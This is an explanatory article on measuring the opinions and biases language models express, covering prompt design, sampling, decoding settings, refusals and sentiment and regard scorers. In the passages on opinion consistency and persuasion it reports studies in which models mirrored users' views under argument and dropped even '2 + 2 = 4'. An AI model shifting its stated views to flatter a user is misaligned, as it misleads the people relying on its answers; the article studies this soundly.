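# Measuring the opinions language models express: sentiment, regard, and separating a base model's bias from the effects of fine-tuning

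## What it means for a language model to express an opinion

A language model expresses an opinion when it generates text that portrays a person, a group or an idea favorably or unfavorably. Researchers estimate such opinions by giving a model the same prompts many times, scoring each response and averaging the scores. They use the results to check chatbots for prejudice, to study online communities through models trained on their posts, and to find out how a round of training changed a model. An early study, *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), compared the sentences that two language models wrote about women and men, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. The main difficulty since then has been working out where a model's opinions came from, because most models in use are built from an earlier model, and part of what researchers measure in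 the later model was already present in the earlier one.

### How a model comes to write what it writes

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, it draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the passage, and repeats. If the model gives "friendly" a probability of 0.06 and "loud" a probability of 0.03 after "The new neighbour is", then over many runs it will write "friendly" about twice as often as "loud", though any single run may produce either word or a different one.

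The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At each step, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. A language model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. It continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because web pages do both.

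Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of text or examples. It starts from the pretrained weights and changes them only in response to the new material, so habits that the material doesn't cover can remain. Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers train the model on example conversations, on people's preferences between answers, or with rewards for good answers. If a researcher instead fine-tunes a base model on a year of posts from a religious forum, the resulting model writes forum posts and has had no post-training.

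### An average over many texts

An expressed opinion, in the sense used from here on, is the average attitude towards a target in a model's sampled text. The target is the group, person or concept that the prompt asks about. An analyst puts target *g* into *K* prompts, samples *N* texts from each, and applies a scorer *s*, which may be a word list, a classifier or another language model, to every text *y*. For a model *M* the estimate is

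$$\bar{s}_M(g) = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(y_{kn})$$

Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, filled six templates, such as "What do you think about XYZ?", with various words for 15 groups. This gave them 266 prompts, and they generated 50 texts per prompt, or 13,300 from each model. Averaging the scores of these texts can hide how much they vary. If half of a model's texts about a group are warm praise and the other half are abuse, its average score can equal that of a model whose texts are all bland.

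Asking a model for its opinion once is unreliable because the answer can change from run to run. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models the same 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, knowledge and the world ten times each. Two runs of the same model differed on 13% of the questions on average, from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Runs of two different models differed on 22%. An analyst with one answer from DeepSeek and one from another model could therefore hardly tell a difference between models from a difference between runs. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that open text was less consistent across five runs than multiple-choice answers.

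Striking examples are weaker evidence of bias against a group than they seem. If a model writes something vile in 3% of its texts about every group, an analyst who samples 50 texts about one group has a 78% chance of finding at least one vile text to print, even though the model treats all the groups the same. Wald and Pfahler print some appalling sentences but warn that these are not typical of their models. Sheng and colleagues begin with an anecdote in which GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, continued "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute under the name of Hariya". Their evidence comes from the 500 texts per group and type of prompt that they went on to sample from a smaller version of GPT-2, where prostitution came up frequently as an occupation.

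Taking more samples reduces only the randomness in a model's answers, and the average still depends on the questions asked. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel P. (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, then had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. Earlier research with abstract questionnaires had placed such models left of centre, but on the referenda they sided most with centrist parties. When he put the referenda in four national languages, one model's votes agreed across languages 98% of the time and another's only 50%. A long conversation can also change a model's answers. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued with models until some abandoned the claim that 2 + 2 = 4. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models that took a position under direct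 questions often came to mirror the user once the user began to argue.

A language model that expresses an opinion does not necessarily believe it. A base model has learned to continue all sorts of documents, so if a prompt reads like the start of a rant, the model will tend to continue the rant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare such a model to an author. They argue that it makes sense to discuss what a character in a story believes, but that attributing beliefs to the model that generates the story "may be fraught". They say post-training refines one character, the assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character.

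Language models may still have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a model 16 different questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a given patient should be tested for kidney disease. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, which they read as a degree of belief, could predict some of the answers from the others. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. However, each case involved a definite unknown fact, unlike a question such as "what do you think about women?" Smolin and Wilder also treat any single response as a noisy measurement of the belief, not as the belief itself. Calling an opinion "expressed" leaves open whether the model holds it, because the average describes only the model's text.

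### Bias as unequal portrayal

Here, "bias" means that a model portrays comparable groups unequally, which is close to Wald and Pfahler's definition. Sheng and colleagues add that the difference must be systematic, since two averages over random texts are almost never exactly equal. The groups must also be comparable, as Muslims, Christians and Jews are. A lower score for famines than for picnics is not bias.

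A difference that meets this definition isn't necessarily unfair. Honest writing about poverty mentions debt and hunger, so most scorers will rate it lower than honest writing about wealth. To call a particular gap unfair, someone has to argue that it is larger than the subject matter alone would produce.

Scorers also differ in what they measure. Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is overall. Regard is how good or bad a text makes its target look. Stance is whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral on a stated position, such as that recreational cannabis should be legal. Sentiment and regard often agree, but Sheng and colleagues give an example where they differ: "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." The sentiment is negative because the event is sad, but the regard is positive because XYZ comes across as kind.

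Unequal portrayal can do more than one kind of harm. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) separates representational harm, where a system spreads a damaging picture of a group, from allocational harm, where a group ends up with less of something tangible. A model that disparages applicants from one country does representational harm, and it may also do allocational harm if an employer relies on it. The paper's list of harms includes disparagement, which an average score can detect fairly directly, and erasure, the lack of adequate representation of a group, which an average score can easily miss because the missing texts are never scored.

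Slanted text influences the people who read it. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about public issues with an autocomplete tool that researchers had tilted to one side. Their attitudes afterwards were closer to the tool's position. Most of them hadn't noticed the tilt, and warnings did not help. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, a summary at the top of a mock search page had a similar effect. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people chose character traits for strangers' faces. Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped than they had been without help, and recommendations that went against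 the stereotypes reversed the bias. In the writing and trait experiments, the researchers chose the slant and made it consistent. These experiments don't measure how much a small average difference, spread over thousands of ordinary texts, influences readers.

### Three jobs and the comparisons they need

The same scores can serve different purposes, and much confusion comes from using a comparison that suits one purpose to draw conclusions for another.

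**Auditing a model.** An auditor wants to know how a model, in the form people use, portrays its targets. The auditor compares the model's portrayals of different targets with each other, or with an outside benchmark such as a human survey. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with five ways of prompting. It found that, on disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to back the side whose language the prompt used. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models rate invented job applicants, tenants and others, sampled 200 answers per description, and compared the results with those of about 500 people for each task. The origin of a slant doesn't matter for an audit, because a tenant whom a chatbot rates lower is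 affected the same way whether the slant came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

Researchers can use a language model as an instrument for studying a community. They fine-tune a base model on what the community has written, prompt it about various targets, and take its answers as a sign of the community's attitudes. Wald and Pfahler did this with six collections of posts, including ones from the stock-trading forum WallStreetBets, a Christian forum and a Muslim forum. They describe an earlier model, CommunityLM, which Jiang and colleagues built in 2022 to compare Democrats with Republicans. Because the conclusion is about people, the posts have to represent those people, and the scores have to reflect the posts rather than the base model. Raw scores can't be compared fairly across forums, since a model fine-tuned on a pandemic forum produces gloomy text about everyone. Wald and Pfahler therefore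 mostly compared the differences between groups within each model.

To find what fine-tuning changed, we can compare the same model before and after it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a short questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored within the human range on good, safe and alive, and the post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three. In this pair of models, the more negative view appeared with post-training, but someone who tested only the post-trained version might have attributed it to gloomy text from the internet.

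In the Llama result, the starting model lacked the trait. It causes more trouble when the starting model already has the trait, as in Wald and Pfahler's experiment. They built all their community models from GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open base model that is small by current standards. Before fine-tuning it, they measured its mean sentiment, on a scale from −1 to +1, at 0.427 for text about rich people and 0.007 for text about poor people. Any model built on GPT-Neo starts with that gap of 0.420. All six fine-tuned models also scored the rich above the poor, though by less than GPT-Neo did. Someone who looked only at those six could report that stock traders, Christians and Muslims all look down on the poor, even though the gap was there before the model was trained on any of their posts.

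Some of the gap may not even reflect how the model portrays anyone. Wald and Pfahler point out that their sentiment scorer counts "poor" as negative and "rich" as positive, and that generated replies tend to repeat the words of the prompt. An auditor can still report 0.420 as a fact about GPT-Neo's text under that scorer, provided the report includes this caveat. To learn anything about the forums, an analyst has to use GPT-Neo as the baseline model, subtracting its scores from those of each fine-tuned model.

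## Choosing prompts and sampling the model's answers

Subtracting GPT-Neo's scores from those of a fine-tuned model only makes sense if both models answered the same prompts under the same settings. The choice of prompts and settings also affects the scores, sometimes enough to reverse which group scores higher. An analyst has to decide what kind of text to prompt with, which words stand for each group, how to draw the samples, and what to do with answers that can't sensibly be scored.

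### Forms of prompt

The simplest prompt is the beginning of a sentence with a slot for the group. Sheng and colleagues wrote ten of these, five that invite a description of how others see someone, such as "XYZ was known for", and five that invite an occupation, such as "XYZ worked as" or "XYZ earned money by". Filling the slot with each of six groups gives 60 prompts. Sentence openings suit a base model, which is pretrained to continue text, and the prompts for two groups differ by only a word or so. But the opening also influences the topic. GPT-2 wrote more negatively about men than women after the first five openings, but the reverse after the occupation openings. An analyst who used only one set would have reported a bias against one sex and missed the reversal.

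Wald and Pfahler wrote prompts that look like social media posts. Two of their six templates are statements, "I am (a) XYZ" and "My friends are XYZ", and the other four are questions, such as "How would you describe XYZ?" They had fine-tuned their models on pairs of posts and comments, so each prompt served as the post and the model generated the comment. Unlike sentence openings, the statements elicit how a community replies to someone who claims to belong to a group. For example, their cryptocurrency model generated "Stop being poor" in reply to a self-described poor person. These replies are harder to control than completions of a sentence opening, because they can be insults, jokes or advice about something else.

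Handwritten prompts are limited by what their writers thought of. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, argued that such prompts can misrepresent how biased a model is on more natural text, so they took theirs from Wikipedia. They kept the first six to nine words of each sentence, including the mention of the profession, person, religion or ideology. This gave them 23,679 prompts about 43 groups, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". They also scored the original Wikipedia sentences for comparison, and most of the models they tested showed larger biases than Wikipedia did.

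Natural openings are harder to compare across groups. BOLD uses real people's names to indicate race and gender, and an opening about Bruce Lee starts a different biography from one about Isaac Hayes. A gap between Asian Americans and African Americans may partly reflect whom Wikipedia writes about. Dhamala and colleagues removed one such difference, occupation, by using only actors for the gender prompts. BOLD's coverage is also uneven, with 7,657 openings for four racial groups but 639 for seven religious categories. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that BOLD is only in English and may inherit Wikipedia's biases.

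*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts based on real requests to measure what assistants write for their users, who rarely ask a chatbot to finish a Wikipedia sentence. The team filtered 1.77 million real messages to chatbots for requests to write something about a political issue. Annotators replaced the issue with a slot and removed any words that leaned for or against it, but left the spelling mistakes, as in "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Combining the 3,916 resulting templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, positive and negative framing, gave 2,490,576 prompts. With neutral framing, one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same category of answer in at least half its texts on 180 of the 212 issues, though for 69 of those 180 the answer was neutral or ambivalent. Prompts like these measure what an assistant writes by default, which may differ from the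 opinion it gives when asked.

Survey items elicit opinions directly. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements, and the respondent marks how strongly they agree with each. An analyst who uses a survey written for people can often compare the model's answers with human ones. CommunityLM rewrote survey questions as prompts that its models could respond to freely. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* criticizes fixed options because a model that would tell a real user it has no opinions must still pick an option, which the analyst then records as its view. A questionnaire also has no user whose views the model could copy.

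That study used five-turn conversations instead, with a second language model playing the user. In half of them the simulated user asks for an opinion and presses harder each turn, and in the other half it debates the topic without ever asking. The user can be undecided, in favour or against, so 38 topics, three kinds of user and two styles make 228 conversations per model. A judge model then labels the final answer as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. An assistant that supports legal cannabis with all three users has a view that doesn't depend on the user, while one that supports it with supporters and opposes it with opponents is mirroring them. Across 13 assistants, the median rate of mirroring was 50% of topics when the user asked for an opinion and 79% when the user argued.

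Conversations give noisier results than single prompts. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, only 117 pairs ended with the same label. The simulated user also introduces arguments, so the result depends partly on how the model responds to pressure. The method only works with models that can hold a conversation, so it is poorly suited to comparing an assistant with its base model.

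### Differences that come from the template

Small changes in wording can change a measured bias substantially. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, edited templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. Depending on the task and the edit, the bias score fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%. The largest fall was in judging whether one sentence follows from another and the largest rise was in filling in missing words, so the figures don't carry over directly to open-ended text.

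The bias measured in generated text can also depend on the choice of prompts and the length of the text. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, gave GPT-2 the gender prompts from BOLD and a set of handwritten ones such as "The woman is the most". They divided the mean toxicity of the texts about women by that of the texts about men. With ten new tokens per text, the ratio was 1.07 for BOLD and 1.27 for the handwritten prompts. With 50 tokens, it was 1.43 for BOLD and 1.23 for the handwritten prompts, so which set showed the larger gap depended on the length of the text.

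Templates can also disadvantage one group. English-language writers often mention that someone is Black but not that someone is White, so "White president" sounds odder than "Black president". Linguists call this markedness. A template that swaps one word for the other therefore compares an ordinary sentence with an unusual one. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, had language models classify the sentiment of such sentences. On one set of templates, most models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the sentences were about White people than for the average group. Taken at face value, this would be a bias against White people.

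Kohankhaki and colleagues hypothesize that markedness is the cause, but they measured how models classify sentences, not the text models write. The problem may also be shrinking, since the largest gap between two racial groups in that error rate averaged 0.207 in Llama 2 13B and 0.020 in the newer Llama 3 8B. An analyst can check for the effect by adding prompts that name no group, such as "The person worked as". If the texts about "the White person" are much more negative than those about "the person", the odd phrasing may be a cause.

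Template sentences can also exaggerate the differences between groups in a model's internal representations. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), paraphrasing them into more natural sentences cut the measured separation between groups by roughly half, but the groups remained easy to tell apart. Some biases persist when prompts are reworded. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had models rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their residents. Two models were retested with new wordings, and neither showed less bias only under the original wording. The largest change was in how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. Reversing the rating scale raised its refusals on intelligence from 10% to 61% in one setting.

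Using several templates and reporting each one's result separately guards against most of this. If a gap has the same sign under nearly all of them, it is unlikely to be caused by the wording of one template. But if all the templates have the same oddity, such as mentioning a person's race where writers normally wouldn't, their results will still share the error it causes.

### Words for a group

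Prompts should also name each group in more than one way. Wald and Pfahler used 91 words and phrases for their 15 groups, and found that average sentiment differed between words for the same group. With only one word per group, an analyst can't tell an attitude towards the group from an association with the word.

The lists should match across groups, which is hard to do. Wald and Pfahler's words for Christians were "Christians" and "Christianity", but their list for Jews had four terms for people and none for Judaism. A gap between the two groups may therefore partly reflect the difference between naming a religion and naming people. Their list for White people included "American" and "European", which bring in nationality. Their list for poor people included "homeless" and "beggar", which describe more extreme circumstances than "poor" does.

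Whether a prompt names a group with a noun or an adjective may also matter. Wald and Pfahler noticed a difference between the two, which fits a theory that nouns amplify bias. "A Jew" puts a person in a category, while "Jewish" mentions one of their attributes. They gave no figure for the difference and recommended further research. Until someone measures it, it is safer to use the same mix of nouns and adjectives for every group.

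Some words used to name a group have other meanings, which can distort the group's score. GPT-Neo's mean sentiment was higher for bisexual people, at 0.309, than for any other sexual orientation. Wald and Pfahler thought the surprisingly positive scores might come from other uses of the keyword "bi". Similarly, "straight" can describe a road, "broke" is also a verb, and "Indian" can refer to Native Americans. Using personal names to signal a group doesn't solve the problem, since "Christian" is both a first name and a religious label, and names can also suggest age and class. Reading about twenty texts for each word will catch most of these cases. An analyst who drops a word should do so before looking at the scores, and for every model in the comparison.

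### Temperature and other decoding settings

Decoding settings control how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. The main one is temperature, written τ, which turns the probability *p*(*w*) of each token into

$$p_\tau(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, so the model in the earlier example still writes "friendly" twice as often as "loud". At a temperature of 0.5 it writes "friendly" four times as often, because the formula squares the ratio. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Beam search instead extends several candidate texts side by side and keeps the most probable.

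The wording of the request seems to affect a model's answers to a political questionnaire much more than temperature does. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four small assistants using ten wordings, such as "Choose one of the following options" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". They also tried two values each for temperature, top-k and the number of beams. For each factor they computed *F*, the ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation within them, which is around 1 when the factor has no effect.

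| Factor | *F* for the economic score | *F* for the social score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | 3.4 to 102, significant in all four models | 818 in Gemma 3, 1.5 to 1.8 in the others |
| Temperature | at most 0.53 | at most 0.07 |
| Top-k | at most 0.10 | at most 0.12 |
| Number of beams | 84 in Falcon 3, at most 1.0 in the others | 43 in Falcon 3, 16 in Llama 3, at most 3.2 in the others |

Wording moved the economic score in every model, but it clearly moved the social score only in Gemma 3. Kamal and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moved the scores, and they conclude that decoding settings matter little. In these results, that is true of temperature and top-k but not of beams in Falcon 3. The temperature result is weaker than it looks, because the software may have ignored the temperature and taken the most probable answer. That would explain why the average scores of Falcon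 3 and Mistral on a second questionnaire were identical at both temperatures, to within rounding error. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

Open-ended text is more sensitive to temperature. Akyürek and colleagues found that with ten-token texts, lowering GPT-2's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed which sex received the more toxic text. Other results are mixed. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali stereotypes, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased models' agreement with biased statements from 0.36 to 0.43 but had no consistent effect on bias in the text they generated. *DIF* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, found that changing the temperature added a lot of noise with no clear pattern.

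A temperature of 1 without top-k or top-p is a reasonable default for estimating an expressed opinion, because the average over samples then reflects the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favors the model's most likely phrases and can hide attitudes that it expresses less often. An audit of a chatbot should instead use the settings its users get. In either case, the baseline and fine-tuned models need identical settings, or part of the difference between them may come from the decoding.

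### Length and number of samples

Sheng and colleagues kept at most the first sentence of each text, while Wald and Pfahler kept between 25 and 50 words. A longer text has more room to express an opinion but can also drift further from the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues show that length can greatly affect the results. In GPT-2's continuations of BOLD prompts, text about Sikhism was 18 times as toxic as text about Hinduism after 10 tokens, and 3.8 times as toxic after 40. Such large ratios can be unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so the difference between the two means is usually safer to report.

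Cutting the output after the first sentence works for a base model that is finishing that sentence, but works badly for an assistant that opens with a remark about being an AI before answering. For assistants, it is better to score the whole answer, with the same length limit for every group.

Analysts should also average over all the samples they draw, unless their concern is rare abuse, in which case the worst text is the right one to measure. Some earlier work reported only the most toxic of 25 texts per prompt. When Akyürek and colleagues took only the most toxic of GPT-2's 20 texts per prompt, toxicity was 1.32 times as high for Hispanic and Latino Americans as for European Americans. When they used the ten most toxic, the ratio fell to 1.05.

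### Refusals, repetition and stray topics

Analysts often delete a model's refusals before scoring, since "I can't assist with that request" describes no one, but this can hide unequal treatment. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models never refused. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found uneven refusals. Among religious groups, every model tested refused most often for Jews and Muslims.

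Scoring refusals along with the other answers can understate a model's bias. Suppose a model's real answers about a group average −0.4 and it refuses half the prompts. If each refusal counts as 0, the group's average rises to −0.2, and the model looks less negative about a group it often refuses to discuss. Kashif and colleagues found that one of their scorers, a language model, flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, but the ratio fell to 2.03 when they included refusals. HurtLex, a word list, did score the refusals as harmful, but only because it contained the word "can" and the software had split "can't" in two.

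They advise reporting each group's refusal rate next to the average score of the real answers, and separately counting answers that begin with a disclaimer and then comply. Searching for stock phrases finds most refusals. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a keyword search caught 168 of the 171 refusals identified in a hand check of 504 answers, with no false positives. But small details can still distort the count. Kashif and colleagues' original search pattern missed twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because those refusals contained a curly apostrophe. With that pattern, they would have reported 1.15 times as many refusals for North Koreans as for Americans, when the true figure was 1.76.

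Base models can get stuck repeating themselves. To prevent this, Wald and Pfahler used a setting that stops any run of three tokens from occurring twice in a text. The setting makes the text more natural, but it also alters the model's probabilities and can prevent the model from repeating a long group name. Identical texts from separate samples should all stay in the data, because how often a model writes something is part of what the average measures.

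Generated texts also stray from the target. In an example from Akyürek and colleagues, a model given a prompt about "the ladies" wrote a sentence calling some man a fool, and the classifier counted its toxicity towards the score for women. Wald and Pfahler found that many texts were ambiguous, or concerned a related group or several groups at once. Nearly every text from their WallStreetBets model was abusive or dealt with banning a user from Reddit. In their earlier attempts, models trained for more than two passes through the data tended to ignore the prompt.

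Deleting off-topic texts by hand can bias the results, since an analyst may be quicker to call an embarrassing text irrelevant. It is better to hide the scores while marking which texts are about the target, then report the on-topic share for each group and calculate the averages with and without the off-topic texts. A gap between groups that disappears when the off-topic texts are excluded came from those texts rather than from how the model portrayed the groups.

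### The arithmetic of one design

Wald and Pfahler's 91 keywords and six templates could have produced 546 prompts, but many would have been ungrammatical, such as "I am (a) women", and they ended up with 266. They sampled 50 texts per prompt from each model, which gave 13,300 texts per model and 93,100 across GPT-Neo and its six fine-tuned versions.

That averages about 887 texts per group, but the shares were unequal. Christians had two keywords, which allow at most 12 prompts and 600 texts, while homosexual people had ten, which allow up to 60 prompts and 3,000 texts. The groups may also have received different mixtures of templates, since a plural noun fits the questions but not "I am (a) XYZ". If so, part of the gap between two groups could come from the difference between statements and questions.

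When keywords fit different numbers of templates, the analyst also has to choose how to weight them. Suppose one keyword fits six templates and its texts score 0.4 on average, while another keyword for the same group fits two templates and its texts average 0. Pooling all the texts gives (6 × 0.4 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 0.3, while weighting the two keywords equally gives 0.2. Either choice is defensible, but the analyst should make it before seeing the scores.

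A balanced design, in which every group gets the same templates in the same proportions, avoids both problems. For example, four keywords for each of 15 groups and six templates that accept every keyword give 15 × 4 × 6 = 360 prompts. Sampling each prompt 50 times produces 18,000 texts per model, or 1,200 per group. That is about a third more text than Wald and Pfahler generated.

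## Scoring the answers by sentiment, regard or stance

Few analysts can afford to have people rate 18,000 texts per model, so they use a program to score each text. What the score measures depends on the program. For example, most readers of "The woman was a very good worker, but the town was horrible" will think well of the woman, but a widely used sentiment scorer gives the sentence −0.57 on a scale from −1 to +1. That score mostly reflects the description of the town, so it would mislead an analyst who wanted to know how a model portrays women.

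### Sentiment from a word list

The scorer in this example is VADER, short for Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built it for tweets and other short posts, using a word list and five rules. They collected over 9,000 words, slang terms, abbreviations and emoticons, and had ten people rate each one from −4 to +4. They dropped entries that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed widely, which left about 7,500. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

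The rules adjust these values for exclamation marks, capital letters, degree words such as "very", the word "but", and negation. Hutto and Gilbert found the rules by having two experts go through 800 tweets. To measure the size of the first three adjustments, they wrote variations of 30 tweets and had people rate those too. Writing a word in capitals, for example, made a tweet 0.733 points more intense on average.

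The published program, Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, scores the sentence about the woman as follows:

1. It looks up each word. Only "good" (1.9) and "horrible" (−2.5) are on the list, so the other words count as 0.
2. "Very" stands just before "good" and adds 0.293, which makes 2.193.
3. "But" halves the values before it and multiplies the values after it by 1.5. "Good" falls to 1.097 and "horrible" becomes −3.75.
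4. The sum is *x* = −2.65, which the program squeezes into the range from −1 to +1:

$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+15}} = \frac{-2.65}{\sqrt{(-2.65)^2+15}} \approx -0.57$$

If the sentence had called her "not a very good worker", the program would also have multiplied the value of "good" by −0.74, turning 2.193 into −1.62.

The last step tends to push longer texts towards the ends of the scale, even if no single sentence in them is extreme. "The book was good" scores 0.44, which matches the output in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*, while a text that contains "good" ten times and no other listed word scores 0.98. For outputs of 50 words or so, scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results is better.

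Analysts who want labels instead of scores also have to choose cut-offs, and the published advice conflicts. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) counted a text as positive above 0.05 and negative below −0.05, while vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 and −0.5 as the typical values. "The book was good" is positive by the first pair of cut-offs and neutral by the second, so analysts who report only the share of positive texts need to state which pair they used. They can avoid choosing cut-offs by averaging the scores instead.

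On about 4,200 tweets, the kind of text VADER was made for, its scores correlated with the average of 20 human raters almost as well as a single rater's did (0.881 against 0.888). VADER is also fast, gives the same text the same score every time, and lets an analyst see exactly which words produced a score. But it doesn't distinguish between senses of a word, such as the "catch" in a contract and a fisherman's catch, and it doesn't identify whom a negative word is about.

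### Sentiment from a trained classifier

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. People mark several thousand texts as positive, neutral or negative, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its predictions match their labels as well as possible. For a new text *y*, the classifier then gives a probability for each label. A common way to get a single score is to subtract:

$$s(y) = p_{\text{positive}}(y) - p_{\text{negative}}(y)$$

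A text with probabilities of 0.7 for positive, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for negative scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. This number mixes how positive the text is with the classifier's confidence. A probability of 0.99 for "positive" means the label is very likely, but the text may be only mildly pleasant.

Hutto and Gilbert compared VADER with several kinds of classifier on tweets, film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces. On three of the four, VADER matched or outperformed classifiers trained on the same kind of text. Those classifiers were simple by current standards. Newer ones usually start from a pretrained language model that has already learned a lot about how words combine, so they need far fewer labelled examples.

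Some of the drawbacks that Hutto and Gilbert listed still apply. A classifier depends on training examples that are similar to the texts it will score, and it is hard to find out why it gave a particular score. One trained on film reviews may do badly on forum comments full of irony and slang. Neither kind of sentiment scorer is built to separate the tone of a text from its portrayal of the target.

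### Regard

Sheng and colleagues introduced regard because sentiment scorers missed obvious slights. They ran two scorers on "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", and both rated it neutral. The sentence is calmly worded, but most people would think less of XYZ after reading it. Regard is meant to measure that effect. They count a model as biased against a group if its sentences make readers think less highly of that group than of another.

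Their annotators had to judge how a sentence affects most people's regard for XYZ, counting what XYZ is or does but not what merely happens to XYZ. "XYZ was murdered by a neighbor" therefore has no effect on regard. Being fired usually reflects on the person, but being laid off usually doesn't. Working as a doctor raises regard, working as an escort lowers it, and working as a waitress has no clear effect. For sentiment, the same annotators judged only the language, so "Evolution makes no sense" is negative whether or not the annotator believes in evolution.

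These labels depend on what annotators take "most people" to think, so regard reflects the values of a particular time and place. Some readers admire a woman who is "aggressive in defending her policies" and others don't. Sheng and colleagues gave such sentences a separate label for opposing views and later left those sentences out.

#### Building the dataset

Sheng and colleagues generated 100 GPT-2 texts from each of the 60 prompts described earlier and cut every text to at most one sentence. They scored these 6,000 texts with VADER and, for each prompt, randomly picked three that it rated positive and three that it rated negative, for a total of 360 samples. They replaced the mention of the group with "XYZ" so that the group, such as Black or White people, couldn't influence the annotators.

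Three annotators labelled each sample for both sentiment and regard. Besides positive, negative and neutral, they could choose either of two mixed or special labels (for regard, partly good and partly bad, or good to some readers and bad to others) or mark the text as nonsense. Sheng and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where *P*ₒ is the observed rate at which pairs of annotators agree and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. With all six labels, kappa was 0.50 for sentiment and 0.49 for regard. With only positive, negative and neutral, it was 0.60 for sentiment and 0.67 for regard. If those three labels are about equally common, 0.67 means that two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of the texts.

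People agreed on regard about as well as they did on sentiment, even though regard might seem the vaguer notion. The higher pair of figures somewhat overstates agreement, though, because it leaves out the labels annotators used for difficult cases.

Sheng and colleagues used the majority label as the official one and kept a sample only if that label was positive, negative or neutral. This left 302 samples: 117 negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive. They removed about one in six, including the texts that most annotators found mixed.

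#### Why job descriptions separate sentiment from regard

Sheng and colleagues used openings about how others see someone, which they call respect contexts, and openings about jobs, which they call occupation contexts. For each kind, they computed Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the same texts.

| Measures compared | Respect | Occupation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated sentiment and annotated regard | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
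| VADER and annotated sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and annotated regard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

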